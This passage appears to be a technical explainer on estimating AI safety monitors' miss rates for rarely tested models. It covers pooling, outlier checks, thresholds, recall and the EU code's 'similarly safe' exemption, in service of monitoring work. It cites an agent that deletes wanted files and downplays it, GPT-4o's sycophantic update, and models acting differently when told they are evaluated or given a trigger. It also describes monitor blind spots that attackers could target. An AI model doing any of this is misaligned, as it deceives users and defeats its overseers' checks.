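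A surprising result isn't proof that the model is different. If an operator tested 100 models 20 times each, and all of them belonged to the group, there would still be a 26 per cent chance that at least one had 8 or more misses.

### A feature that signals harm in one model

The same thing can happen to a classifier's weights. Suppose one input is 1 when a coding agent's final message mentions tidying up the workspace. For most agents this mention is harmless, and the shared weight is 0. But one agent tends to write it after deleting files the user wanted, so the true weight for that agent is 3, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 20.

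If the spread between models is 0.5 and the agent's few labels give an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1, pooling multiplies that estimate by 0.2. The fitted weight is then 0.6, which multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.8. If the classifier would otherwise put the chance of harm at 1.8 per cent, the phrase should raise it to 27 per cent but raises it only to about 3. A monitor that flags anything above 10 per cent would miss these messages unless they contained some other sign of harm.

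Here, too, the estimate of 3 suggests that the agent is atypical. If it were typical, its estimate would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or 1.12, and would reach 3 less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But if standard errors are equal, a classifier with 4,096 inputs would produce about 15 estimates that high by chance for each monitored model. An engineer can investigate one surprising miss rate, but can't easily tell which of 15 surprising weights reflects a real difference.

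### Roberto Clemente

Statisticians call this the Clemente problem, after the best hitter among the 18 baseball players that Efron and Morris studied. Clemente hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats of the season. Shrinkage predicted he would hit .290 for the rest, and he hit .346. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the error to the usual combination of a normal prior and squared error, which moves every player's estimate the same fraction of the way to the average. They point out that a larger prior variance doesn't fix this, because it reduces shrinkage for ordinary players too.

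The miss-rate example has the same problem. With a spread of 15 points instead of 4, the estimate for 8 misses in 20 would be 36 per cent. But a model with no misses in 20 would get an estimate of 1.3 per cent, and 20 tests are far too few to support an estimate that low.

Clemente is a weaker example of the harm from pooling than he seems, because his own early average was almost as inaccurate as the pooled prediction. The pooled prediction was 56 points (thousandths) of batting average too low, and his early average was 54 points too high. An early average of .400 was also not very surprising for the group. Under Efron and Morris's assumptions, a player would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, so there was roughly an even chance that at least one of the 18 players would. Efron and Morris knew from other seasons that Clemente was exceptional. An operator may likewise have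 reasons outside the test results to treat a model as unusual, such as a new training method, and should take them into account.

### Death rates at small hospitals

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, publishes heart-attack death rates for individual hospitals on its Hospital Compare website. Its formula adjusts for patients' age and health, then shrinks every hospital's effect toward one national average. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) analysed records of 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals and concluded that the formula underestimates how much worse hospitals with few heart-attack patients typically perform.

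Critics told Medicare that its method for assessing hospitals masked the performance of small ones. In a report to the agency, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, a committee of statisticians (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) replied that small hospitals' own rates are too unstable to publish unadjusted. If a hospital treats two heart-attack patients, its observed death rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, while its true rate is almost certainly between 5 and 25 per cent. Strong shrinkage is therefore appropriate, but the national average may be the wrong value to shrink toward. The committee made it a top priority to evaluate targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics.

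The committee was more cautious about using the number of patients treated as one of those characteristics. Low numbers may partly result from poor care, because patients avoid hospitals with bad results. Some small hospitals perform well, and a target based on size would unfairly count against them. Poor results at small hospitals could also come from inadequate adjustment for how ill their patients were. The committee saw a stronger case for using the number of beds, because patients' choices don't affect it.

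Silber later returned to the question with George, Ročková and other colleagues in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015). They analysed 377,615 heart-attack cases at 4,289 hospitals, half of which had no more than 79 cases. When they allowed the target to depend on patient numbers, the average odds of death were about 28 per cent higher at a hospital with a tenth as many patients. A death rate of 15 per cent at the larger hospital would then correspond to about 18 per cent at the smaller one. The revised formula also made better predictions for patients in the following six months. The predictions improved further when they added nurses and junior doctors per bed, the ability to perform certain heart procedures, and an interaction between the patient's age and the hospital's patient numbers.

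Each small hospital had too few patients to show that it wasn't average, but their combined data clearly showed that small hospitals as a group were not. George and colleagues therefore reject the common belief that shrinkage can do no harm. When the target is wrong, shrinkage does the most damage to the estimates based on the least data.

Rarely tested models could differ from well-tested ones as a group, for example because their developers also do less safety training. The number of tests would then be a useful covariate, though it is ambiguous in the same way as patient numbers. A team may test one model heavily because it is popular and another because someone has noticed a problem.

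### A drug that worked poorly in one cancer

Hospitals visibly differ in size before their data are pooled, but the patients in VE-BASKET, a trial of the drug vemurafenib, all had a mutated BRAF gene, the characteristic that seemed to matter most. Vemurafenib blocks the protein this gene produces and was highly effective against melanomas with the mutation. The trial tested it on patients who had the mutation in other types of cancer. *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* reports a response rate of 37.1 per cent among 62 patients in one part of the trial.

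According to *Agnostic Administration of Targeted Anticancer Drugs*, however, the drug failed to produce high response rates in colorectal cancer, and almost every publication on treating cancers by mutation uses this failure as a warning. Colorectal tumours have large amounts of another protein, EGFR, which starts an alternative signal when the drug blocks BRAF. Drugs of this kind do help colorectal patients when doctors combine them with other treatments.

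*A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* describes a trial that planned to enrol 13 patients with each type of cancer and treated a response rate of 15 per cent as the threshold for an inactive drug. Suppose, with invented figures, that the other types respond at an average of 40 per cent and that the prior gives this average the weight of 20 patients. If none of 13 colorectal patients responds, the pooled estimate is 8/33, or 24 per cent, which is above the threshold and makes a useless treatment look active. Under this prior, the chance of seeing no responses in 13 patients is only 0.7 per cent.

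Two AI models can similarly share an architecture and a developer but fail through different mechanisms. If the operator knows the mechanism, they can include it as a covariate, as EGFR could have been in the cancer trial. Otherwise, they need a method for detecting when a model does not fit the group.

### Capping the movement

Efron and Morris's remedy limits how far shrinkage can move any one estimate. They tried two caps on the baseball data, one that let a player's average move by at most 0.68 standard errors and a looser one that allowed a little over 0.9. The predictions for Clemente became .351 and .334, both much closer to .346 than the original .290.

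In theory, the tighter cap keeps 80 per cent of the expected reduction in total error. It also lowers the maximum expected squared error for any one player from 4.6 to 1.5 times the error without pooling. In the actual season, the tighter cap raised the total squared error from 5.0 to 5.8, while the looser cap reduced it to 4.5.

The cap made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who hit .178 early in the season and .316 afterward. Ordinary shrinkage predicted .244, but the tighter cap held the prediction to .218, as if his bad luck showed that he was an unusually weak hitter. A cap limits shrinkage in the same way for an exceptional model and an unlucky one, so both estimates stay close to the model's own data.

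For 8 misses in 20, the observed miss rate is 40 per cent and its standard error is 11 points. Capping the shift from pooling at 0.68 standard errors gives an estimate of 33 per cent. Penalising the size of the deviation is equivalent to a cap of one standard error, which is why it gave 29 per cent for the same data.

### Priors with heavier tails

Under a normal prior with a spread of 4 points, a true miss rate of 40 per cent is practically impossible. Priors with heavier tails allow for a few extreme models, so the amount of shrinkage depends on how far a result lies from the group. Pericchi and Perez compare two such priors. With a double exponential prior, the movement toward the average levels off as the result becomes more extreme, much as it does under Efron and Morris's cap. With a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, the movement eventually falls toward zero and the estimate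 returns to the model's own data.

Both priors gave a smaller total squared error than the James–Stein formula on the baseball data. An 80 per cent prediction interval for Clemente included his actual average with the heavy-tailed priors but not with a normal prior. Near the centre, the heavy-tailed priors shrink estimates slightly more than the normal prior does, so they keep the benefit of pooling for ordinary players.

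In the miss-rate example, a Cauchy prior centred on 10 per cent, with the same quartiles as the normal prior, gives an estimate of 31 per cent for 8 misses in 20. Heavy-tailed priors like this one protect an unusual model mainly once it has been tested enough to stand out. Ash and colleagues considered a related prior for hospitals, a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, and found that it gives almost the same estimate as a normal prior when a hospital's own result is within two standard errors of the average. A result of 2 misses in 5 is the same 40 per cent miss rate as 8 in 20, but it is only 1.4 standard errors from the group average, so heavy tails help much less.

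### Letting a model leave the group

A mixture prior explicitly allows for two possibilities, that a model belongs to the group or that it does not. The blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) recommends mixtures for problems where some parameters are similar and others are very different. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues developed one for medical trials that test a drug on several groups of patients at once, in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata* (2015). They were concerned that ordinary hierarchical methods borrow too much information from other groups when estimating results for extreme ones.

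Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the new model doesn't belong to the group, and that if it doesn't, every miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

1. If the model belongs to the group, the chance of exactly 8 misses in 20 is 0.215 per cent.
2. If it does not, every number of misses from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so the chance is 1/21, or 4.76 per cent.
3. The data therefore favour leaving the group by a factor of 22. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the new odds are 22 to 9, which makes the probability of leaving 71 per cent.
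4. The estimate is 18 per cent inside the group and (1 + 8)/(2 + 20), or 41 per cent, outside it. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives 34 per cent.

The table compares the remedies for four sets of results. All figures are miss rates in per cent.

| Method | 2 misses in 5 | 4 misses in 20 | 8 misses in 20 | 160 misses in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary partial pooling | 13 | 13 | 18 | 36 |
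| Cap of 0.68 standard errors | 25 | 14 | 33 | 38 |
| Cauchy prior | 17 | 14 | 31 | 40 |
| Mixture, 10% chance of leaving | 18 | 13 | 34 | 40 |

All three remedies nearly double the estimate for a model with 8 misses in 20 tests, but they hardly change it for one with 4 misses, a result that is not very unusual for the group. For a model with two misses in five tests, the mixture raises the estimate only from 13 to 18 per cent, because that result is about twice as likely outside the group as inside it. Ash and colleagues expected the same problem at hospitals with few deaths. The cap raises the estimate to 25 per cent, but it would do so for every model with that result, and about 9 per cent of models in the group would have at least two misses in five tests.

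The main drawback of the mixture is that the operator has to choose the prior weight. With 8 misses in 20, a 1 per cent chance of leaving would give an estimate of 22 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance would give 40 per cent. With only a few monitored models, the operator can't settle this choice from the data. Neuenschwander and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires more demanding decisions about priors and a good understanding of the context. For sycophancy, where models from different developers behaved quite differently, an operator has reason to choose a higher weight than for harmful requests.

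The software guide *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)* (Wojciekowski, 2026) repeats some of the original simulations. In one scenario, a drug works for 50 per cent of patients with one type of cancer and 10 per cent of patients with three others. The unusual type has only ten patients, but its estimated response rate averages 47 per cent over 10,000 simulated trials. The prior gives each type a 50 per cent chance of not belonging to the common groups, much higher than the 10 per cent in the miss-rate example.

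The unusual type raises the average estimates for the others by about half a percentage point, compared with a scenario where all four types respond at 10 per cent. For one of them, the chance of wrongly judging the drug promising rises from nearly zero to 5 per cent.

Wojciekowski also reanalyses a real trial of the drug imatinib in ten types of sarcoma. None of the 13 patients with one type responded, nor did either of the two patients with another. The mixture estimates a response rate of 5 per cent for the first type and 13 per cent for the second, so when no patients respond, its estimate stays close to zero only if there are enough of them.

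### Checking for outliers

An operator can also keep ordinary pooling for the estimates and check separately whether each model fits the group. Suppose the check raises an alarm when a model that fits the group would have less than a 1 per cent chance of so many misses. If a model's true miss rate is 40 per cent, 20 tests will trigger the alarm 75 per cent of the time, since it requires at least seven misses. Five tests will trigger it only 9 per cent of the time, since it requires at least four. The operator also has to investigate false alarms, about one for every 100 ordinary models with 20 tests each.

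The operator should leave out the model under examination when estimating the group's mean and standard deviation, because including an outlier can make it look normal. If ten well-tested models have miss rates that average 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points, adding a well-tested model at 40 per cent raises the standard deviation to almost 10 points. The larger standard deviation also weakens shrinkage for the other ten. Ash and colleagues recommend checks that leave out one hospital at a time, and suggest giving influential outliers less weight when fitting the formula so that they still stand out.

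Checking several rarely probed models together can reveal a problem that no individual check could. George and colleagues test Medicare's estimates this way, by adding up the predictions for many hospitals and comparing the total with what happened. Suppose an operator has 30 rarely probed models with five tests each, and the monitor misses 30 of the 150 harmful responses, an average of only one per model. If the group prior predicts 15 misses in total, with a standard deviation of 3.8, the actual total is almost four standard deviations above the prediction. The operator would learn that rarely probed models need their own shrinkage target, though not which of them are worst.

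### Reporting observed and pooled rates together

The simplest protection is to report that the monitor missed 8 of 20 responses alongside the pooled estimate of 18 per cent. Readers can then see both the poor result and how few responses it is based on. But observed rates attract attention even when they are mostly noise. If 100 models from the group were tested five times each, about nine would have an observed miss rate of 40 per cent or more.

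Ash and colleagues suggest another figure, the probability that a hospital's true death rate exceeds some limit. If the operator sets the limit at a miss rate of 20 per cent, a new model has about a 2 per cent chance of exceeding it under the group prior. After 8 misses in 20, that chance rises to about 31 per cent with ordinary pooling and to 79 per cent with the mixture. Even the 31 per cent is a much clearer warning than ordinary pooling's estimated miss rate of 18 per cent, which is below the limit. The probability is therefore useful for deciding when to investigate, but it depends on what the operator assumes about unusual models.

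### Training for the worst model

Better estimates don't change which responses a monitor flags. To improve the monitor on an unusual model, an engineer can change what training tries to achieve. If L̄ₘ is the monitor's average loss on model m, ordinary training with equal weight on each of M models minimises

(L̄₁ + L̄₂ + … + L̄_M)/M,

while training for the worst model minimises the largest of L̄₁, …, L̄_M.

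Suppose two monitors have the same false-alarm rate. The first has a miss rate of 10 per cent on each of ten models and 40 per cent on an eleventh. The second has a miss rate of 18 per cent on each of the ten and 20 per cent on the eleventh. The first has the lower average, 12.7 per cent against 18.2, but the second does better on its worst model, 20 per cent against 40. The second monitor's miss rate is also 8 percentage points higher on each of the other ten models, which may be a bad trade if those ten have nearly all the users. It is a better trade if attackers can choose which model to use, since they will look for the one with the weakest monitoring. OwlSight's poor result on instruction following for GLM is the kind of weakness that an average can hide and a worst-model objective would penalise.

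Training for the worst model also requires enough examples to identify it. The largest measured loss often comes from a model that was tested on few examples and scored badly by chance, so the engineer may weaken the monitor for every model to correct a problem that doesn't exist. Pooling the loss estimates before choosing the worst model would reduce this risk, but it would also make a real problem harder to find.

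Another difficulty is that large neural networks can memorise 20 training examples. The training loss for the rarely probed model then falls almost to zero while the monitor still misses new failures. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group training of neural networks needed much stronger regularisation than usual to improve results on new data. Giving the unusual model its own deviation avoids worsening results for the other models, but the deviation still has to be estimated from the same 20 examples.

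### Failures that nobody has sampled

All these methods start from recorded failures. If a particular kind of failure makes up 5 per cent of a model's harmful responses, a random sample of 20 harmful responses will contain no example of it 36 per cent of the time. If it makes up 1 per cent, the sample will contain none 82 per cent of the time. When tests never provoke the failure at all, the observed rate, the pooled estimate and the mixture will all be reassuring, and training for the worst model will have no examples of it to use.

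*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published in May 2025, describes such a case in an update to GPT-4o. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI thought the likely cause was a combination of training changes. One of them was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

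Before OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Pooling data from earlier versions of GPT-4o would have made the sycophancy harder to detect, because those versions lacked the new combination of training changes and would have pulled any estimate toward their more moderate behaviour.

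OpenAI did know two things that test scores would not have shown. It had changed the rewards, which was a reason not to treat the new version as exchangeable with the old ones, and some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable test results and user reactions, and later called that decision a mistake.

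## Setting thresholds and measuring recall for a rarely probed model

Data from other monitored models can give a rarely probed model a usable classifier, but the operator still has to choose a threshold for that model and measure what share of its harmful responses the monitor catches. Pooling also frees labels for this testing. If the classifier is trained only on other models' data, the operator can keep all 20 of the rarely probed model's known failures for measuring recall.

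Suppose that on well-tested models the classifier's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless responses and 2.5 for harmful ones. A threshold of 1.645 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The table shows how the same threshold performs on a new model.

| Scores on the new model | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on the other models | 0.96 | 5% | 80% |
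| All scores 0.5 lower | 0.96 | 1.6% | 64% |
| All scores 0.5 higher | 0.96 | 13% | 91% |
| Only harmful responses score lower, by 1 | 0.86 | 5% | 44% |

When all the scores shift together, the operator can see the shift in the new model's harmless responses and move the threshold by 0.5 to restore the original error rates. If only the harmful responses score lower, the monitor misses more than half of the failures while the harmless scores look normal, so the operator can detect the problem only with harmful examples from the new model.

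### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

Alpman and Altun tested how much the choice of harmless examples matters when setting a threshold. They set a threshold to flag 5 per cent of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset, then applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble unsafe ones. A simple probe moved from another model flagged 31 per cent of them, and the target model's own probe flagged 27 per cent. Most of the extra false alarms therefore came from the change in prompts rather than from moving the probe.

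They then split XSTest's 250 safe prompts in half at random, set the threshold on one half and measured false alarms on the other. Over 100 splits and all 30 pairs of models, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5 per cent. Any monitor, good or bad, must give this result if the prompts used to set the threshold and the later prompts come from the same source, because a new harmless prompt is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n harmless scores, the new prompt has a k/(n + 1) chance of scoring above it. With 125 prompts and k = 6, that is 4.8 per cent.

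The formula gives the average false-alarm rate over many possible samples. A threshold based on one sample of 125 prompts typically has a rate about 2 percentage points above or below that average. For a target of 1 per cent, using 10,000 harmless responses reduces the typical error to 0.1 points, and most deployed models produce that many quickly.

The operator can often skip labelling this sample. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about one harmful response, which barely affects the threshold. But suppose 1 per cent of responses are harmful and the monitor catches 80 per cent of them. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of all traffic would then flag only about 0.2 per cent of harmless responses, instead of the intended 1 per cent, and would miss more harmful responses than necessary.

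Meeting the target false-alarm rate is no evidence that a monitor has good recall. The table shows Alpman and Altun's results on XSTest's unsafe prompts, with every threshold set to give 5 per cent false alarms on the safe prompts.

| Probe | Recall |
|---|---|
| Simple, target's own | 86.0% |
| Simple, transferred by rotation | 81.1% |
| Logistic, transferred by rotation | 50.7% |
| Simple, transferred with anchors | 40.6% |
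| Logistic, transferred with anchors | 6.2% |

The logistic probe transferred by rotation had an AUROC of about 0.90 on this task, yet it missed half of the unsafe prompts.

### One pass mark for 14 models

An operator might prefer to set one threshold in advance and use it for every model. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) examined how well this works for a scanner that checks whether someone has removed a language model's safety training. The scanner judges whole models rather than single requests, so it isn't a safety monitor, but it also depends on a common threshold.

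The scanner runs 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts, such as harmful content. Each pair contains a harmful prompt and a similar harmless one. The scanner measures how far apart the two groups are in the model's activations, and the model passes if the distance is above 3.5 standard deviations.

Messenger scanned 14 models, which gave 42 distances, and estimated the uncertainty of each by repeatedly resampling the 16 pairs. For 26 of the 42 distances, the 95 per cent confidence interval included the threshold of 3.5, so a different set of 16 pairs could have changed the verdict. The median interval was 3.4 wide, almost as large as the threshold. Of the six ordinary chat models that passed on harmful content, only two would have passed if Messenger had judged them by the lower end of the interval.

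The threshold was also uncertain. When Messenger left out one model at a time and recalculated it from the other 13, the threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 and correctly classified only 10 of the 14 omitted models. A common threshold therefore needs a reasonable number of models to set it and enough prompts from each model to apply it. More prompts would narrow the intervals but would not correct a threshold that is wrong for a particular model.

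### What a few failures can show

Suppose the monitor misses 4 of a new model's 20 known failures. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 per cent interval for the miss rate runs from 6 to 44 per cent. If the true rate were 6 per cent, the monitor would miss four or more about 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 44 per cent, the monitor would miss four or fewer about as often. Using only this model's data keeps the interval valid even if the model is nothing like the others, but it also makes the interval wide. Even with 20 misses among 100 known failures, it would run from 13 to 29 per cent.

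When the monitor misses nothing, only the upper limit matters. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Failures tested, none missed | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
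|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

An operator who wants to show from one model's data alone that the miss rate is below 5 per cent needs about 60 failures with no misses. Pooling can justify a tighter upper limit with fewer tests, but only by assuming that the model resembles the others. Reporting the exact interval from the model's own data next to the pooled estimate shows how much the conclusion depends on that assumption.

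The same rule applies to how often a model produces harmful responses. If reviewers find none in 3,000 random responses, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that answers a million prompts a day would produce 1,000 harmful responses daily.

These calculations require independent tests, which attack data rarely provide. If a red team produces 20 failures by using each of four attacks five times, the monitor will tend to catch or miss all five versions of an attack together. With c results per attack and a correlation of ρ between them, n results are worth about

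n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 failures are worth about seven, and the upper limit after no misses rises from 14 to 36 per cent.

The operator must also find the failures without relying on the monitor. If reviewers look only at flagged responses, every failure they find is one the monitor caught, and measured recall is 100 per cent however many it misses. User reports, random audits and red-team attacks avoid this problem. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports that monitors are 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the model refuses as one it answers. Operators therefore have to measure recall separately for each monitored model, on the requests that model answers.

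### HiBayES: pooling test results at several levels

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released software for fitting hierarchical models to test results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a structure in which results belong to a narrow test, the test belongs to a broader domain, and the domain's results belong to a particular language model. In one version,

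log-odds of success = μ + uₘ + vₘ,d + wₘ,d,s,

where μ is the overall average, uₘ is language model m's deviation from it, vₘ,d is the further deviation in domain d, and wₘ,d,s is the deviation on test s within that domain. Each kind of deviation has its own spread, which the software estimates along with everything else.

Luettgau and colleagues used this version to compare GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding tests and two reasoning tests. On DS-1000, a coding test with 1,000 questions, the 95 per cent interval was 47 to 53 per cent for GPT-4o and 34 to 40 per cent for Claude. On BoolQ, a reasoning test with 3,270 questions, it was 80 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o and 75 to 78 per cent for Claude. GPT-4o also came out ahead on both in ordinary significance tests, as one would expect, since shrinkage hardly changes estimates based on so many questions.

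To estimate a monitor's recall, an operator could count each flagged failure as a success and use kinds of harm as the domains. The operator would also need to add a term for each kind of harm, shared across all monitored models. The domain deviations above are separate for each language model, so without shared terms, the fit would not carry over a weakness at catching cyber-attacks to a new model, even if the monitor had that weakness on every well-tested model. Luettgau and colleagues include similar shared terms in another example, where a task's difficulty affects every language model.

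The priors would also need to change. In the comparison of GPT-4o and Claude, the prior gives a 95 per cent chance that each spread is below 0.2 in log-odds, but miss rates that average 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points have a spread of about 0.44. Twenty failures would be too few to outweigh that prior, as the thousands of questions in the comparison easily could. If the fitted spread between models were 0.1, 20 tests would get a weight of only about 2 per cent, compared with about a quarter at a spread of 0.44, so the new model's estimate would be almost entirely the average of the others.

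Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, though their examples don't check estimates from such small samples against a known answer. The example with shared terms comes closer to the conditions of expensive safety tests. Several language models attempted 165 agent tasks from the GAIA benchmark, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a language model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A fit that gave each task its own success rate explained the data better than one that treated the attempts as independent. Repeated attempts at a task are correlated, as are five versions of one attack, so an operator with a small budget learns more from ten different attacks than from running one attack ten times.

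### Choosing questions with item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. The benchmarks measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. The chance that model m gives the desired answer to question j is

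1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))),

where θₘ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ determines how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The questions have the same a and b for every model, which is complete pooling. Each model has its own ability, and a normal prior pulls it toward the average, which is partial pooling.

If P is the chance of the desired answer and a is the question's sharpness, the information a question gives about ability is a²P(1 − P). A question with a 50 per cent chance of the desired answer is about 25 times as informative as an equally sharp one with a 99 per cent chance. An adaptive test therefore chooses the most informative question for the current estimate of ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats.

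On three benchmarks, about ten questions chosen this way (1 to 3 per cent of the full benchmark) estimated the full score with 18 to 34 per cent less error than ten random questions. The advantage was greatest for short tests. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that a single safety ability explained only 47 per cent of the variation between models, while three abilities (strictness in refusing, truthfulness and handling of context-dependent harm) explained 77 per cent. An operator who shrinks one overall safety score may therefore be combining behaviours that vary separately.

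A short test is useful for a rarely probed model, but its questions were chosen using models tested earlier. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which all the models did equally well or equally badly, since these cannot distinguish one model from another. If a new model would fail a question that every earlier model passed, the short test will not reveal it. An operator can reduce this risk by adding back some of the removed questions at random.

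The method also measures how models behave rather than how well a monitor catches them. Using it to measure recall would require the same harmful examples for every monitored model. This is practical for probes that classify requests but harder for probes that classify responses, because each model writes its own harmful responses.

Item response theory can also flag a model whose answers do not fit the common pattern. Suppose a model of a given ability has a 95 per cent chance of passing an easy question and a 10 per cent chance of passing a hard one. The probability of passing only the easy question is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the probability of passing only the hard one is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Both results give a score of one out of two, but the second is 171 times less likely. A person-fit statistic calculates how likely the model's full set of answers is and compares the result with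 what is normal at that ability.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the statistic by telling models that they were being evaluated and should therefore be as cautious as possible. They set the threshold so that 10 per cent of ordinary models would raise a false alarm. The statistic detected 90 per cent of cases where models changed their behaviour only in their weakest category of harm, and 97 per cent where they changed it only after a trigger phrase. It detected only 35 per cent of cases where models became more cautious on every question, because their answers looked like those of a naturally cautious model.

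Comparing a new 40-question ability estimate with the model's earlier record caught 84 per cent of these uniform changes. A rarely probed model usually has no such record, so the operator would have only the person-fit statistic. The experiments also relied on prompt instructions, and a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

### Which responses to label next

The operator should spend new labels where they will most improve the estimate of how many harmful responses get through. Suppose a monitored model produces E harmful responses a month, its estimated miss rate is p, and the prior and the tests together count as N observations. The standard deviation of the estimated number of misses per month is then

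E · √(p(1 − p)/(N + 1)).

The table shows this calculation for four invented models, using the Beta(5.5, 49.5) prior from earlier sections. The last column repeats the calculation assuming a 10 per cent chance that each model doesn't belong to the group.

| Model | Harmful responses a month | Misses so far | Uncertainty in monthly misses | Same, if the model may not belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
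| A | 10,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 92 | 92 |
| B | 2,000 | 2 of 20 | 69 | 72 |
| C | 2,000 | 8 of 20 | 88 | 274 |
| D | 50 | 0 of 5 | 2 | 2 |

Which model to label next depends on how much new labels would reduce the uncertainty. Ordinary pooling favors model A because so many people use it, but 50 more labels would reduce its uncertainty only from 92 to 90, compared with 69 to 53 for model B. Model C should come first, because its results so far suggest that it may be unlike the others, and a few dozen more tests would largely settle whether it is. Model D has the fewest tests but can wait, unless its failures are much more harmful than the others'. The operator can account for that by multiplying E by the damage a typical failure causes.

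Poor test results may mean that a model is unusual, and so may a large change in the threshold needed to keep false alarms at 5 per cent. Checking the threshold takes no extra work because it uses harmless traffic. A new training method or a poor person-fit result would also justify collecting more labels.

Within one monitored model, responses near the threshold are often the most useful to label for training, for the same reason that questions a test-taker has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly are the most informative about their ability. Measuring recall also requires labels for responses that the monitor scored as clearly harmless.

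Suppose the monitor leaves a million responses unflagged in a month, 10,000 of them just below the threshold. The operator labels 1,000 of those 10,000 and finds five harmful ones. Each stands for ten responses, so the monitor probably missed about 50 in this group. The operator also labels 1,000 of the other 990,000 and finds none. By the 3/n rule, that group could still contain almost 3,000 harmful responses. Nearly all the uncertainty about recall therefore comes from the low-scoring group.

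### When the EU accepts evidence from a similar model

Regulators also have to decide when evidence about one AI model can substitute for evidence about another. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter for the most advanced models. According to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the code's chairs assumed while drafting it that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the chapter's obligations.

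Companies that sign the code must normally have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, which apply when a company cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts or when the model has already proved comparably safe. The code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls models that meet the second exception "similarly safe or safer" and also exempts companies from publishing summaries of their safety reports on them.

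To use the exemption, a company must show that its model is similarly safe to another model that already complies with the code. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison depends on benchmark results and other characteristics, such as architecture. A company usually has this information only about its own models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can rely on the evidence from Opus.

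The chapter defines "model" as a single version in such comparisons. Evidence about one version therefore doesn't automatically cover a later version with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and the company has to repeat the comparison.

In statistical terms, the code allows near-complete pooling of two versions once someone judges them exchangeable. A shared architecture is weak evidence for that judgement. Messenger scanned Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and a copy altered to stop it refusing requests. The two had the same architecture and nearly the same separation between harmful and harmless prompts (4.66 and 4.54 standard deviations), yet the original complied with one of 20 harmful prompts and the altered copy with all 20.

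Even a short benchmark of harmful requests would have revealed that difference, but a benchmark reveals only the kinds of failure it tests for. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well on its release tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The exemption also concerns the AI model's risks, not its monitor's performance, so a company that uses it still has to set the monitor's threshold on the new version's harmless traffic and measure recall on the new version's own failures.
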